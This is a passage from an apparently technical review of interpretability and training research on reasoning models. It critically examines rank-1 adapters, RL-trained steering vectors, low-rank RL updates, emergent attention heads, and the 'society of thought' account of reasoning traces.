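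Multiplying the column (2, 1, −1) by the row (1, 0, 3) gives a matrix in which every row is a multiple of (1, 0, 3). Suppose the input is (4, 5, 1). Its product with the row is 4 × 1 + 5 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 7, so the output changes by 7 times the column, or (14, 7, −7). A rank-1 change therefore computes one number from the input and adds a fixed direction to the output, scaled by that number. For a square matrix of the width used in Qwen2.5-32B, it takes 10,240 numbers instead of 26 million. Unlike a constant steering vector, a rank-1 change can respond to context, because the number it computes from the input can be zero on most tokens.

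Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so their experiment bears directly on the gap between instruction-tuned and reasoning models. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 problems with traces from DeepSeek-R1. In one version they trained all the weights. In the other they trained only a rank-1 adapter for each of the seven matrices in each of the 64 layers. The scores are percentages:

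| Benchmark | Instruction-tuned | With rank-1 adapters | Full fine-tuning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73 |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90 |

The AIME scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 problems out of 30, so the estimate of the gap recovered is rough. The fully fine-tuned model used for comparison was also trained on only 1,000 examples, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it may lack mechanisms a model would learn from a larger set.

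Each adapter produces one number per token, which makes the change from training unusually easy to inspect. The team trained an SAE on all 448 numbers together and found features for mathematical symbols, numbers, formatting and words of hesitation such as "Hmm". But steering with the adapters' directions gave inconclusive results. Any effect usually required more than 50 times the normal strength, and the model then tended to write "Wait" repeatedly. The features therefore show when the adapters are active, but what the adapters do remains unclear.

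The adapters make up less than 0.03 per cent of the model's size, but that doesn't show that the instruction-tuned model already had the ability. They still contain about 8 million parameters, and the training set has only about 10 million tokens, so they could store a good deal of new material.

### Vectors trained with RL

Steering vectors leave much less room for new material. In Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, the researchers froze four models and used RL to train one constant vector per layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, that comes to 131,072 numbers. They compared the results with RL on all the weights, training and testing on the same collection of problems (accuracy in per cent):

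| Starting model | GSM8K: start | vectors | full RL | MATH: start | vectors | full RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 |

The scores near 1 per cent probably reflect format more than arithmetic, since an answer earned a reward only if the model put it in a box. The last row is the most useful because the instruction-tuned model already answered in a reasonable form. There the vectors recovered all of the gap on GSM8K and 92 per cent of it on MATH. However, they match only light RL training, not a full reasoning model, since full RL brought this model only to 52 per cent on MATH, whereas R1-Distill-Llama-8B scores about 80 per cent on the MATH-500 problems.

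Sinii and colleagues conclude that RL amplifies skills the network already has. This rests on their stated assumption that a steering vector can strengthen existing features but can't create new ones. The assumption is plausible, but it nearly implies the conclusion on its own. A constant vector can also push later layers into a range that ordinary text never reaches, and nobody knows in advance what they will compute there.

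The follow-up study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found that in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, such a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap to full RL. No later layer processes this vector, so it directly affects the choice of the next token. It mainly made "To" more likely as the first word. Just adding "To" to the end of the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. Wang and colleagues found the same effect with their cues. A vector one layer earlier raised accuracy more and also made words about working through a problem more likely, such as "calculations" in place of "solution".

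Vectors trained on a base model also worked in its instruction-tuned version, giving 55 to 94 per cent of the gain from vectors trained on that version. Vectors moved from the instruction-tuned version to the base model gave only 28 to 38 per cent of the gain from the base model's own vectors. Instruction tuning seems to preserve much of what the base model's vectors act on.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to train only 13 numbers, stored in 26 bytes, and a Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion parameters reached 91 per cent on GSM8K. An update that small can select one of many settings but can't hold a method for solving word problems, so the method must have been in the frozen weights. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same performance.

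A tiny change in the weights can raise accuracy a great deal, as it did here and when Wang and colleagues edited one matrix to favour a good opening, but it can't add much knowledge. Judging whether training taught a model something new requires knowing how much information the change could hold, which may be a lot even if the change touches few weights or moves them only slightly.

### The dominant direction of an RL update

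In ordinary RL training, nobody restricts the update in advance, so researchers can ask what form it takes by itself. Singular value decomposition writes the difference between the trained and original versions of a weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 matrices, in order of size:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the first (rank-1) term of each matrix's update, scaled it up to the size of the whole update, and added it to the original weights. Across their RL-trained models, the rank-1 versions kept about 99 per cent of reasoning performance. They describe this as 99 per cent of the gains, but they calculated it by dividing the rank-1 version's accuracy by the fully trained model's accuracy,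 which includes accuracy the model had before RL. If RL raises a model from 70 to 80 per cent and the rank-1 version scores 79.2 per cent, the ratio is 99 per cent, but the rank-1 version has recovered 92 per cent of the gain.

The first term also changed almost linearly during training, so Cai and colleagues could predict the final update from an early stretch of training and speed up RL by up to 2.5 times. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) extrapolates RL in a similar way. Models trained by distillation or other supervised fine-tuning showed neither pattern. Their updates were 10 to 100 times larger, and many terms were needed to reproduce the improvement.

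*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first term is much larger than the next but still accounts for little of the total update, and that without scaling it would have too little effect. If the first term held a tenth of the update's squared size, scaling would make it about three times as strong as RL had made it. Training therefore never produced the rank-1 model, and the claim that "one direction is enough" applies only to a direction made stronger than it was after RL.

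Ye and colleagues also tested what the remaining terms do by keeping only the first term in an RL-trained Qwen2.5-32B. The model's score for following instructions fell from 53.4 to 46.7 per cent, its general knowledge score from 86.5 to 83.4, and its safety score from 86.6 to 82.2. They conclude that the smaller terms preserve abilities outside mathematics, but exaggerating the first term could also have caused the drops.

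In a training experiment, they started from two instruction-tuned models and kept only the first term of the weight update every ten steps. The models earned clearly lower rewards in training than with ordinary GRPO, but did nearly as well on test problems. Much of an ordinary RL update may therefore fit the training problems without improving reasoning on others. Ye and colleagues attribute the dominant direction to the fact that the gradient from each token is itself a rank-1 matrix. But this is also true of supervised fine-tuning, where Cai and colleagues found no dominant direction, so it can't explain why RL differs.

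Other studies decompose the original weights instead of the update. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that RL hardly rotates the strongest directions in a model's weight matrices and leaves their singular values almost identical, while supervised fine-tuning distorts both. It also compares two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, one trained by RL and one by supervised fine-tuning, that performed about equally well in mathematics. Their weights had changed by very different amounts, so the size of a weight change is a poor measure of the ability gained. *ISO* (2026) found that models could keep their gains from RL after researchers restored the original singular values, and that training those values alone brought limited improvement. RL thus seems to work mainly by rotating directions slightly, and these small rotations can still change which features trigger which behaviour.

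### New attention heads

Training can make a model rely more on attention heads it previously used little, though it can't add heads to a network with a fixed design. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for such heads with circuit analysis, which treats the network as a graph. Heads and other components are the nodes, and an edge connects each component to the later ones that take its output as input. The researchers ran a model on a normal prompt and a corrupted one. They scored each edge by how much the sending component's output differed between the runs, multiplied by how strongly the model's final output responds to that difference. The highest-scoring edges form the circuit. A head counts as "emergent" if it appears in the trained model's circuit but not in the baseline's.

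On AIME 2024 problems, the circuit of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math baseline contained 56 attention heads. DeepSeek's distilled model had 32 new (emergent) heads. Park and colleagues' own supervised fine-tuning produced 34, and their two GRPO runs produced 19 and 20. Nearly all the new heads from supervised fine-tuning stayed until the end of training, whereas under GRPO heads entered and left the circuit throughout, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which RL adds heads to the circuit and drops those that don't help.

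The counts are less reliable than they appear. The baseline's normal text began with phrases such as "To determine", and the reasoning models' text with phrases such as "Okay, so I have this problem", so some heads may be new to the circuit only because the text differs. A head whose score rises slightly past the cut-off also looks like an entirely new component, and heads near the cut-off would enter and leave the circuit even if their roles were stable. The baseline is uncertain too. The paper describes it as the instruction-tuned version, but DeepSeek distilled from the base version, so some differences may be due to instruction tuning.

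A better test is to switch the heads off. Park and colleagues set the output of 5 to 10 heads at a time to zero in the distilled models (accuracy in per cent):

| Distilled model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | from the baseline's circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
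| 1.5B | from a trivia circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B | none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | from the baseline's circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| 7B | from a trivia circuit | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

In the small model, removing the emergent heads lowered every score, which fits the new-mechanism account. But removing old heads did more damage on GPQA and AMC, and removing heads used for trivia questions made the model unusable. In the 7B model, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 13 points without the emergent heads. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the gain is about four problems, and much of it may be noise. Changing the strength of heads in the baseline gave equally mixed results. For heads from an early GRPO checkpoint, increasing their strength raised accuracy on MATH from 56 to 60 per cent, but halving it raised accuracy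 to 63.

Park and colleagues also compared Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off. Both modes use the same weights, which makes the comparison unusually clean. Reasoning mode raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30 to 80 per cent, yet every attention head in its circuit also appeared in the circuit for direct answers, which had many more. Heads found only in reasoning mode therefore can't explain the 50-point gain, though training may have built heads that both modes share.

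The changes that most improve reasoning may lie outside attention. When Ward and colleagues removed all the attention adapters from their rank-1 model, it kept 87 per cent of its gain on MATH-500. When they instead removed the adapters from the blocks that process each token separately, it kept 13 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, however, the model lost most of its gain in both cases. The experiment with transcoder adapters also suggests that attention matters less, since the distilled model's attention heads did little without those adapters.

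### Traces as switches between internal states

A study from July 2026 looks at how activations change over a whole trace instead of at single components. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, compared three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B, with their base models. They took one activation per sentence, compressed it to a short vector z, and fitted a statistical model in which the trace is always in one of a few hidden states:

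$$P(s_{t+1}=j \mid s_t=i) = T_{ij}, \qquad z_{t+1} = A_{s_t} z_t + b_{s_t} + \text{noise}$$

Here s is the state at sentence t, T holds the chances of moving between states, and each state has its own rule, A and b, for how z changes. Some fitted states lined up with recognisable stages, such as checking or giving the final answer. The table shows averages over four benchmarks, with the base model's value first:

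| Base model and reasoning model | States in effective use | Chance of staying in a state | Distance from random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 4.6 → 4.7 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, distilled | 2.6 → 5.3 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 3.0 → 5.8 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, QwQ-32B | 5.3 → 5.6 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

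Harrasse and colleagues rely most on the last column, the distance from random switching, because it rises in every pair. But it adds little to the other two columns, the number of states and the probability of staying in the same state. If a model stays in its state with probability p, and moves to each other state with probability at most 1/K, its distance from random switching among K states is exactly p − 1/K. For example, 5.3 states and a staying probability of 0.79 give a distance of 0.60. The formula matches all eight values in the last column to within 0.02. The other two columns show that two pairs gained states, while the remaining two mainly became more persistent.

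The team ruled out several trivial explanations. On GSM8K problems that both models solved, the distilled 14B model stayed in a state for 8.7 sentences on average, compared with 2.9 for its base model. Shuffling the sentences made the fit worse than that of a single rule with no switching. However, each model processed its own text. Reasoning traces are longer and return to the same activities, so the states may differ because the text differs, even if both models would process the same sentence in the same way. Running both models over the same traces, as Ward and colleagues did for backtracking, would test this.

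For the "state swap", Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the state labels inside their fitted statistical model and left the language model unchanged. The statistical model then predicted the next activation less well. This shows that the states have different rules, but it doesn't show whether the states cause good reasoning.

In a separate experiment, the researchers steered the base model's activations. Every 20 tokens, they found which of the reasoning model's states the base model's activation was closest to, looked up the most likely next state, and pushed the activation toward that state. They tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight tries. With steering and eight new tries, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 60 per cent of these problems from GSM8K and 24 per cent from MATH-500, and Llama-3.1-8B solved 46 and 33 per cent.

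The base model scored zero because of how the team chose the problems. A model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem on each try fails eight times in a row 43 per cent of the time, yet it would still have a 57 per cent chance of solving that problem in eight new tries without steering. The steered results should therefore be compared with eight new unsteered tries. The team also added the vector at the last layer, where it acts directly on the next token. Even a real improvement might therefore come from better wording at a few points, as it did with "To", without the base model taking on the reasoning model's sequence of states.

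## Reasoning traces as a debate between several voices

Steering a model, or choosing its first word, raises accuracy by changing the steps that the model writes. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) investigates which kinds of step help. It first compares two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, that started out equally bad at a number game called Countdown. After the same 250 steps of RL training, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent.

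In Countdown, the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target, using each number only once. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The table illustrates the four behaviours with this puzzle:

| Behaviour | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | checks a result | "30 + 4 − 3 is 31, which is too low" |
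| Backtracking | gives up an approach and tries another | "Adding won't work, so let's try multiplying" |
| Subgoal setting | names an intermediate target | "First, let's make 8" |
| Backward chaining | works back from the goal | "32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers must give 8" |

Before RL, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama. Even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked. During training, Qwen verified and backtracked more as its accuracy rose, while Llama still did little of either.

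To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a small set of Countdown traces before RL. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the traces to show chosen combinations of behaviours. After fine-tuning on traces with backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance. After fine-tuning on placeholder tokens of the same length, it stayed at 30 to 35 per cent. Traces that showed the behaviours but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, so Llama wasn't simply learning solutions.

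The placeholder tokens contained no working, so this control rules out length as the explanation but not ordinary working. In another experiment with a better control, the team had a model rewrite mathematical web pages as worked problems, making one set rich in the four behaviours and another with almost none. Each set had 8.3 million tokens, but only the rich one enabled Llama to catch up with Qwen.

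This is good evidence that such behaviours help RL succeed, at least for small models playing one game. It doesn't show which behaviours matter most, because every Countdown set with any of them included backtracking. It also doesn't show what separates reasoning models from instruction-tuned ones, since both models were base models.

### The case for a society of thought

Kim and colleagues argue that verification and backtracking are part of a broader pattern, which they call a "society of thought", in which a reasoning trace is organised like a discussion between several voices. Groups often reason better than individuals, especially when the members know different things and are willing to disagree, and a single writer might gain some of the same benefit by arguing with an imagined opponent. They propose that RL leads models to organise their traces this way by rewarding correct answers.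 They leave open whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

In their main comparison, they gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to the instruction-tuned models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. The instruction-tuned models also had to write out their reasoning, which makes them the right kind of baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro then counted four conversational behaviours in each trace: asking a question and answering it, shifting to another perspective, setting perspectives in conflict, and reconciling them.

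Because longer traces contain more of almost everything, the researchers fitted a regression:

$$Y_{ij} = \beta_{m} + \gamma \log(\text{length}_{ij}) + \mu_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Y is 1 if trace j on problem i shows the behaviour more than once, and 0 otherwise. The term μ stands for everything particular to the problem, such as its difficulty, so the regression compares models on the same problem. The difference in β between two models is the difference in probability that remains after allowing for length. The table gives it in percentage points, followed by the raw average number of instances per trace:

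| Behaviour | R1 minus V3 | QwQ minus Qwen-Instruct | Instances, R1 and V3 | Instances, QwQ and Qwen-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +34.5 | +45.9 | 6.7 and 3.1 | 6.7 and 2.4 |
| Perspective shift | +21.3 | +37.8 | 3.5 and 1.1 | 5.4 and 0.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.2 | +29.3 | 3.2 and 1.5 | 5.3 and 1.0 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 | 2.0 and 0.6 | 2.5 and 0.4 |

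Most of these differences are large and statistically significant. The exception is conflict of perspectives in R1 (p = 0.127). R1's traces contain about twice as many conflicts as V3's, but their greater length accounts for the difference. This is some evidence against a theory in which disagreement exposes errors. The paper's main text gives R1's results for the other three behaviours but reports this one only in the supplement.

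V3's training on material from an R1-series model may be partly responsible, but it should have affected the other three behaviours too, and the gap for those remained wide. The length control is also limited, because reasoning traces are usually much longer than instruction-tuned ones. Where the two ranges barely overlap, the regression has to extrapolate from shorter instruction-tuned traces to estimate what one of the same length would look like. A cleaner test would compare traces of equal length.

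The counts made by the judge, Gemini, are fairly reliable. Its intraclass correlation with another model, GPT-5.2, ranged from 0.80 to 0.91 across the four behaviours, where 1 means perfect agreement. With human ratings, the correlation ranged from 0.63 for questions and answers to 0.86 for conflict. Conflict is also the behaviour in which no difference was found between R1 and V3.

Kim and colleagues also used a scheme that the psychologist Robert Bales devised in 1950 for describing small groups. It covers asking for and giving information, and positive and negative emotional roles. With the same controls, requests for information and both kinds of emotional role were more common in the reasoning models' traces. Antagonism hardly ever occurs, and the negative category also includes expressions of uncertainty, which account for about 60 per cent of the negative instances in R1's traces and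 76 per cent in QwQ's.

### How much of the advantage conversation explains

The team next estimated how much of the reasoning models' higher accuracy passes through these behaviours. They used a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions. For each behaviour, it multiplies the number of extra instances in a reasoning model's trace by the change in accuracy associated with one more instance. These are the four largest contributions, calculated from the published estimates:

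| Behaviour | Extra instances per trace | Accuracy per instance (points) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive roles | 4.0 | +2.0 | +8.0 |
| Question and answer | 4.0 | +0.9 | +3.6 |
| Perspective shift | 3.3 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 2.8 | −0.6 | −1.7 |

The behaviours most typical of a debate have a small negative link with accuracy. The largest positive link comes from positive roles, which in these traces are nearly all expressions of agreement. Agreement may well result from success rather than cause it, because a model that has just found a solution that fits is likely to write "Yes, that works". Similarly, a model that is stuck may write more disagreement, so the negative links don't prove that conflict lowers accuracy.

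The paper gives two values for the part of the advantage that the measured behaviours don't explain. The supplement's text puts it at 0.06 out of a total of 0.26, but the parts listed there add up to only 0.14. The table of estimates puts it at 0.253, which would make the total about 0.33. Social behaviours would then account for about a quarter of the advantage, which fits better with the paper's statement that they explain more than 20 per cent. If the table is right, roughly three-quarters of the advantage has some other source.

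### Strengthening a "surprise" feature

These correlations can't show that conversation improves reasoning, so Kim and colleagues tested this with steering. They used R1-Distill-Llama-8B and an SAE with 32,768 features trained on its layer 15. For each feature, they used a language model to estimate how many of about 50 passages in which the feature was active were conversational. They chose feature 30939 from those that were active mainly in conversation and near the start of a sentence. It is labelled "a discourse marker for surprise, realization, or acknowledgment" and responds to words such as "Oh!". About 66 per cent of its passages were conversational, a higher share than for 99 per cent of features.

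They then added the feature's direction at every token while the model solved 1,024 Countdown problems. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent at a strength of +10 and fell to 23.8 per cent at −10. They also tried ±15 but dropped those settings because accuracy fell. Strengthening the feature made all four conversational behaviours more common, even after controlling for length. All four of the behaviours from Gandhi and colleagues also increased, with nearly six more verifications per trace, though that figure is not controlled for length.

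One of the puzzles asked for 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, the model answered (77 − 46) + (54 / 2.5) + (52 × 1.5) − 3, which uses three numbers it wasn't given and equals 127.6. With steering, it tried many combinations, checked them, and eventually found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77).

The openings of these traces suggest another explanation. The model began with "To achieve the target number 75" without steering, and with "Okay, so I have this problem" when steered. In the experiments with cues, a base model gave longer and better answers after "Okay" than after "To". The distilled model was trained on R1 traces, which typically begin with "Okay", so steering may have returned it to the long traces it had learned to write. The 27.1 per cent would then come from a model that was not writing as it had been trained to. This is only one pair of traces, but the idea is easy to test by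 starting each answer with "Okay" without steering.

The random-feature controls help show how much of the effect comes from conversation. The team steered with 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones, using 16 problems for each. The conversational features did better by 4.2 percentage points on average, a small but statistically significant difference. The surprise feature's gain was 27.7 points, so most of it must come from something more specific than being conversational. Even the 4.2 points may be partly due to position, because only the conversational features had to be active near the start of a sentence, where a model's next step is determined.

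Kim and colleagues estimated that the surprise feature had an indirect effect of 0.066, through the four behaviours from Gandhi and colleagues, and a direct effect of 0.228. The indirect effect is about 22 per cent of the total. The direct effect is whatever the counts of those four behaviours don't capture, so it could include the effects of longer traces or a better opening as well as any benefit from conversation.

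The scoring has a minor weakness. A small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, marked an answer correct if its value matched the target. The description doesn't mention checking which numbers the answer used, though a short program could have done this exactly.

This experiment is weaker evidence than the comparison of R1 with V3 about why reasoning models beat instruction-tuned ones, because the steered model was already a reasoning model. Ward and colleagues found that a backtracking direction made this distilled model backtrack but had no such effect on its base model, so the surprise direction might also do little in an instruction-tuned model. The baseline of 27.1 per cent is the reasoning model's own score, so the experiment does not measure the gap between the two kinds of model.

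### Personalities and expertise

To check whether traces contain several voices, Kim and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to count the perspectives in each trace, describe the expertise of each one, and fill in a ten-question personality test for each one. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* (2026), a commentary on the study, estimates from the published charts that reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives per trace and the other models 1.4, and treats this as one of the most striking results.

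The researchers measured personality diversity as the standard deviation of each trait across the voices in a trace. After they controlled for the number of voices, the largest differences between models were in neuroticism, where R1's standard deviation exceeded V3's by 0.57 points on a five-point scale and QwQ's exceeded Qwen-Instruct's by 0.83. The voices in reasoning models' traces also varied more in agreeableness, openness and extraversion, but less in conscientiousness, and their areas of expertise were further apart.

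To check the judge, the team gave it transcripts of 1,196 public debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers closely followed the true numbers, with a rank correlation of 0.86. It assigned 82 per cent of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. This shows the judge can tell real people apart, but not that it would find only one voice in a text by one careful person, such as a mathematician's working notes, which is the case that matters here.

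The judge would probably count a single voice checking its own work as several voices, because its instructions list words such as "wait", "actually" and "let me check" as signs of a new perspective, along with shifts from calculation to verification or error correction. Self-checking could also explain the personality scores. The test includes items on whether a voice tends to find fault with others and whether it gets nervous easily, so a passage that corrects a mistake will seem disagreeable and one that expresses doubt will seem neurotic. In a chemistry trace, the judge identified a "Critical Verifier" and gave it the lowest possible score for agreeableness.

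Kim and colleagues looked for the same diversity in activations. They had a language model sort the SAE's features by their descriptions, and it classified 5,455 as related to personality and 15,436 as related to expertise. Steering with the surprise feature activated about 316 more distinct personality features and about 391 more distinct expertise features per trace, after controlling for length.

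The labels are too unreliable to support much of a conclusion. Feature 26139 appears in the published list of personality features as "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement", and in the list of expertise features as "mathematical concepts related to integers and their properties". The frequencies before and after steering are identical in both lists, so this seems to be one feature with two incompatible descriptions. The same is true of feature 14476, whose descriptions mention sensational narratives in one list and quantities with their units in the other. On arithmetic puzzles, the mathematical descriptions are much more plausible. (Even a correct label leaves open whether a feature follows a kind of reasoning or just certain words.)

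The team also fed traces by R1 and three instruction-tuned models into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and R1's traces activated a wider range of both kinds of feature in that model. None of the experiments examined the activations of R1 or QwQ, so the evidence about those two models comes entirely from the text they wrote.

### Training on dialogue

The RL experiments avoid many of these problems because they measure accuracy directly. Kim and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-3B base model on Countdown for 250 steps, giving 90 per cent of the reward for a correct answer and 10 per cent for the right format. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent. Questions and conflicts became more common during training, although nothing rewarded them. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160 and then declined, and reconciliation stayed rare.

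The paper illustrates the change with a trace from step 120, in which the judge found two personas, one trying combinations and the other assessing progress. The model had to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44. It tried four combinations, rejected them, and wrote that none seemed to work. It then suggested that the puzzle might be impossible, although 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) solves it. The judge recorded the four attempts as four questions, four perspective shifts, four conflicts and four verifications, so a rising count of conflicts may mean only that the model was testing more answers.

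For a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned base models on either dialogues or monologues before RL. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct wrote both versions for the same 600 problems, 500 of them for training, and both reached the correct answers. In the dialogues, two to four characters with different personalities discussed the problem. Accuracy on Countdown during the RL that followed was (in per cent):

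| Base model | RL step | After dialogues | After monologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40 | 38 | 28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40 | 18 |

This is the strongest evidence for the theory, since only the fine-tuning data differed. However, *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* points out that the two Qwen versions ended up with almost the same accuracy, while the two Llama versions did not. The study itself is inconsistent on this point. A figure caption describes convergence in both models, but the main text describes higher final accuracy after fine-tuning on dialogues. For Qwen at least, dialogue seems to speed up learning without raising final accuracy.

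The dialogues may also have contained more checking than the monologues. The instructions for writing the dialogues included a statement to the characters that disagreement could help, while those for the monologues called only for step-by-step reasoning. In one published example, a character wrongly rules out a pair of factors and another character corrects the mistake. The monologue on the same problem contains no mistake to correct. Gandhi and colleagues had already shown that traces with backtracking help Llama learn Countdown, even without multiple characters. Only a comparison with monologues that contain as much checking could separate the effect of dialogue from the effect of checking.

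In the Llama version, the team put all the characters' reasoning into a single block to keep the lengths comparable, and the advantage over monologues was larger than with Qwen. This suggests that a separate block for each speaker is not essential, though the two base models differ in too many ways for the comparison to be strong evidence.

Kim and colleagues also trained models on dialogues about Countdown and then used RL to teach them to classify political claims as true, half true or false. These models learned faster at first than models with no fine-tuning. The experiment didn't include models trained on monologues, so the advantage might come from practice at writing out reasoning in any form.

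### Several voices or one voice checking itself

The evidence for self-checking is stronger than the evidence that it needs a social form, partly because the categories in Kim and colleagues' study overlap. They let one passage count towards both conversational and cognitive behaviours, then used a statistical model to estimate how one affects the other. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), which also sorts reasoning steps using the four behaviours from Gandhi and colleagues, puts each step in exactly one category. It counts the discovery of a failure as verification and the change of course that follows as backtracking.

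Their definition of verification, taken from the Countdown study, was also too narrow for most of the problems. It means comparing a result with the target, as in "25 is not equal to 22", and a chemistry problem has no such target. In the trace with the "Critical Verifier", the judge counted no verification in that voice's first five turns, even when the voice was correcting a molecule's structure. Checks that the definition missed could still count as conflicts or perspective shifts, so the analysis may attribute effects of verification to conversation.

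In contrast, *DialogueReason* (2025) calls the reasoning of RL-trained models "monologue-style" and reports that these models tend to reuse fixed strategies or shift attention unnecessarily. The researchers trained QwQ and Qwen base models to reason through explicit dialogue, which improved results on prompts that contained several problems. QwQ is one of the two models in which Kim and colleagues found a society of thought. The two descriptions can both be true of the same traces, because a text with many objections and no named speakers can be read as a monologue or a debate. But if explicit dialogue improves QwQ's results, its ordinary traces lack at least some of the benefits of a debate.

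The commentary on the study is mostly favourable and finds the fine-tuning experiments persuasive. It notes that steering can't rule out a hidden process that produces both better reasoning and more conversation, and that the personality scores have had little validation. It also offers three readings of the voices. The model may have learned that certain turns of phrase are useful, it may represent several reasoners internally, or it may combine competing hypotheses in a way that happens to read like a conversation. The experiments are compatible with all three, but only the second would amount to a debate inside the model.

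Members of the team have since made a stronger claim. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), they write that conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage on hard reasoning tasks". But the team's causal experiments used Countdown and political claims with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, and they estimate that social behaviours account for only about a quarter of the advantage in R1 and QwQ. Kim and colleagues are more cautious in one respect in the abstract listed for ICML 2026. They claim that dialogue speeds up learning compared with base models but no longer mention the comparison with monologues, although this may only be for brevity.

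No independent replication seems to exist so far. The most useful addition would be to steer an instruction-tuned model with the same feature and measure how much of its gap to a reasoning model this closes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already part of the study, has the same architecture as the distilled model that the team steered.

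## Whether features labelled as reasoning are more than vocabulary

The surprise feature that Kim and colleagues strengthened responds to words such as "Oh!". Researchers often look for reasoning features in a similar way, by picking those that are active around words reasoning models use a lot. A feature chosen this way might reflect a step in the model's reasoning, or it might only detect the words.

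### Features chosen by their words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, studied R1-Distill-Llama-8B with an SAE of 65,536 features at layer 19. They compared DeepSeek-R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems and listed the words much more frequent in the traces. They then dropped words common in books and chose ten of the rest by hand. Khamadeev and Galichin (2025), in *Reasoning-related features discovered in large language models*, give "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "however" as examples.

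The team's ReasonScore measures how strongly a feature's activity concentrates around the ten words. Let W be the tokens from two before each of these words to three after it, and let μᵢ be the average activation of feature i. Then

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i(W)}{\sum_j \mu_j(W)}\,H_i^{0.7} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i(\text{not } W)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{not } W)}$$

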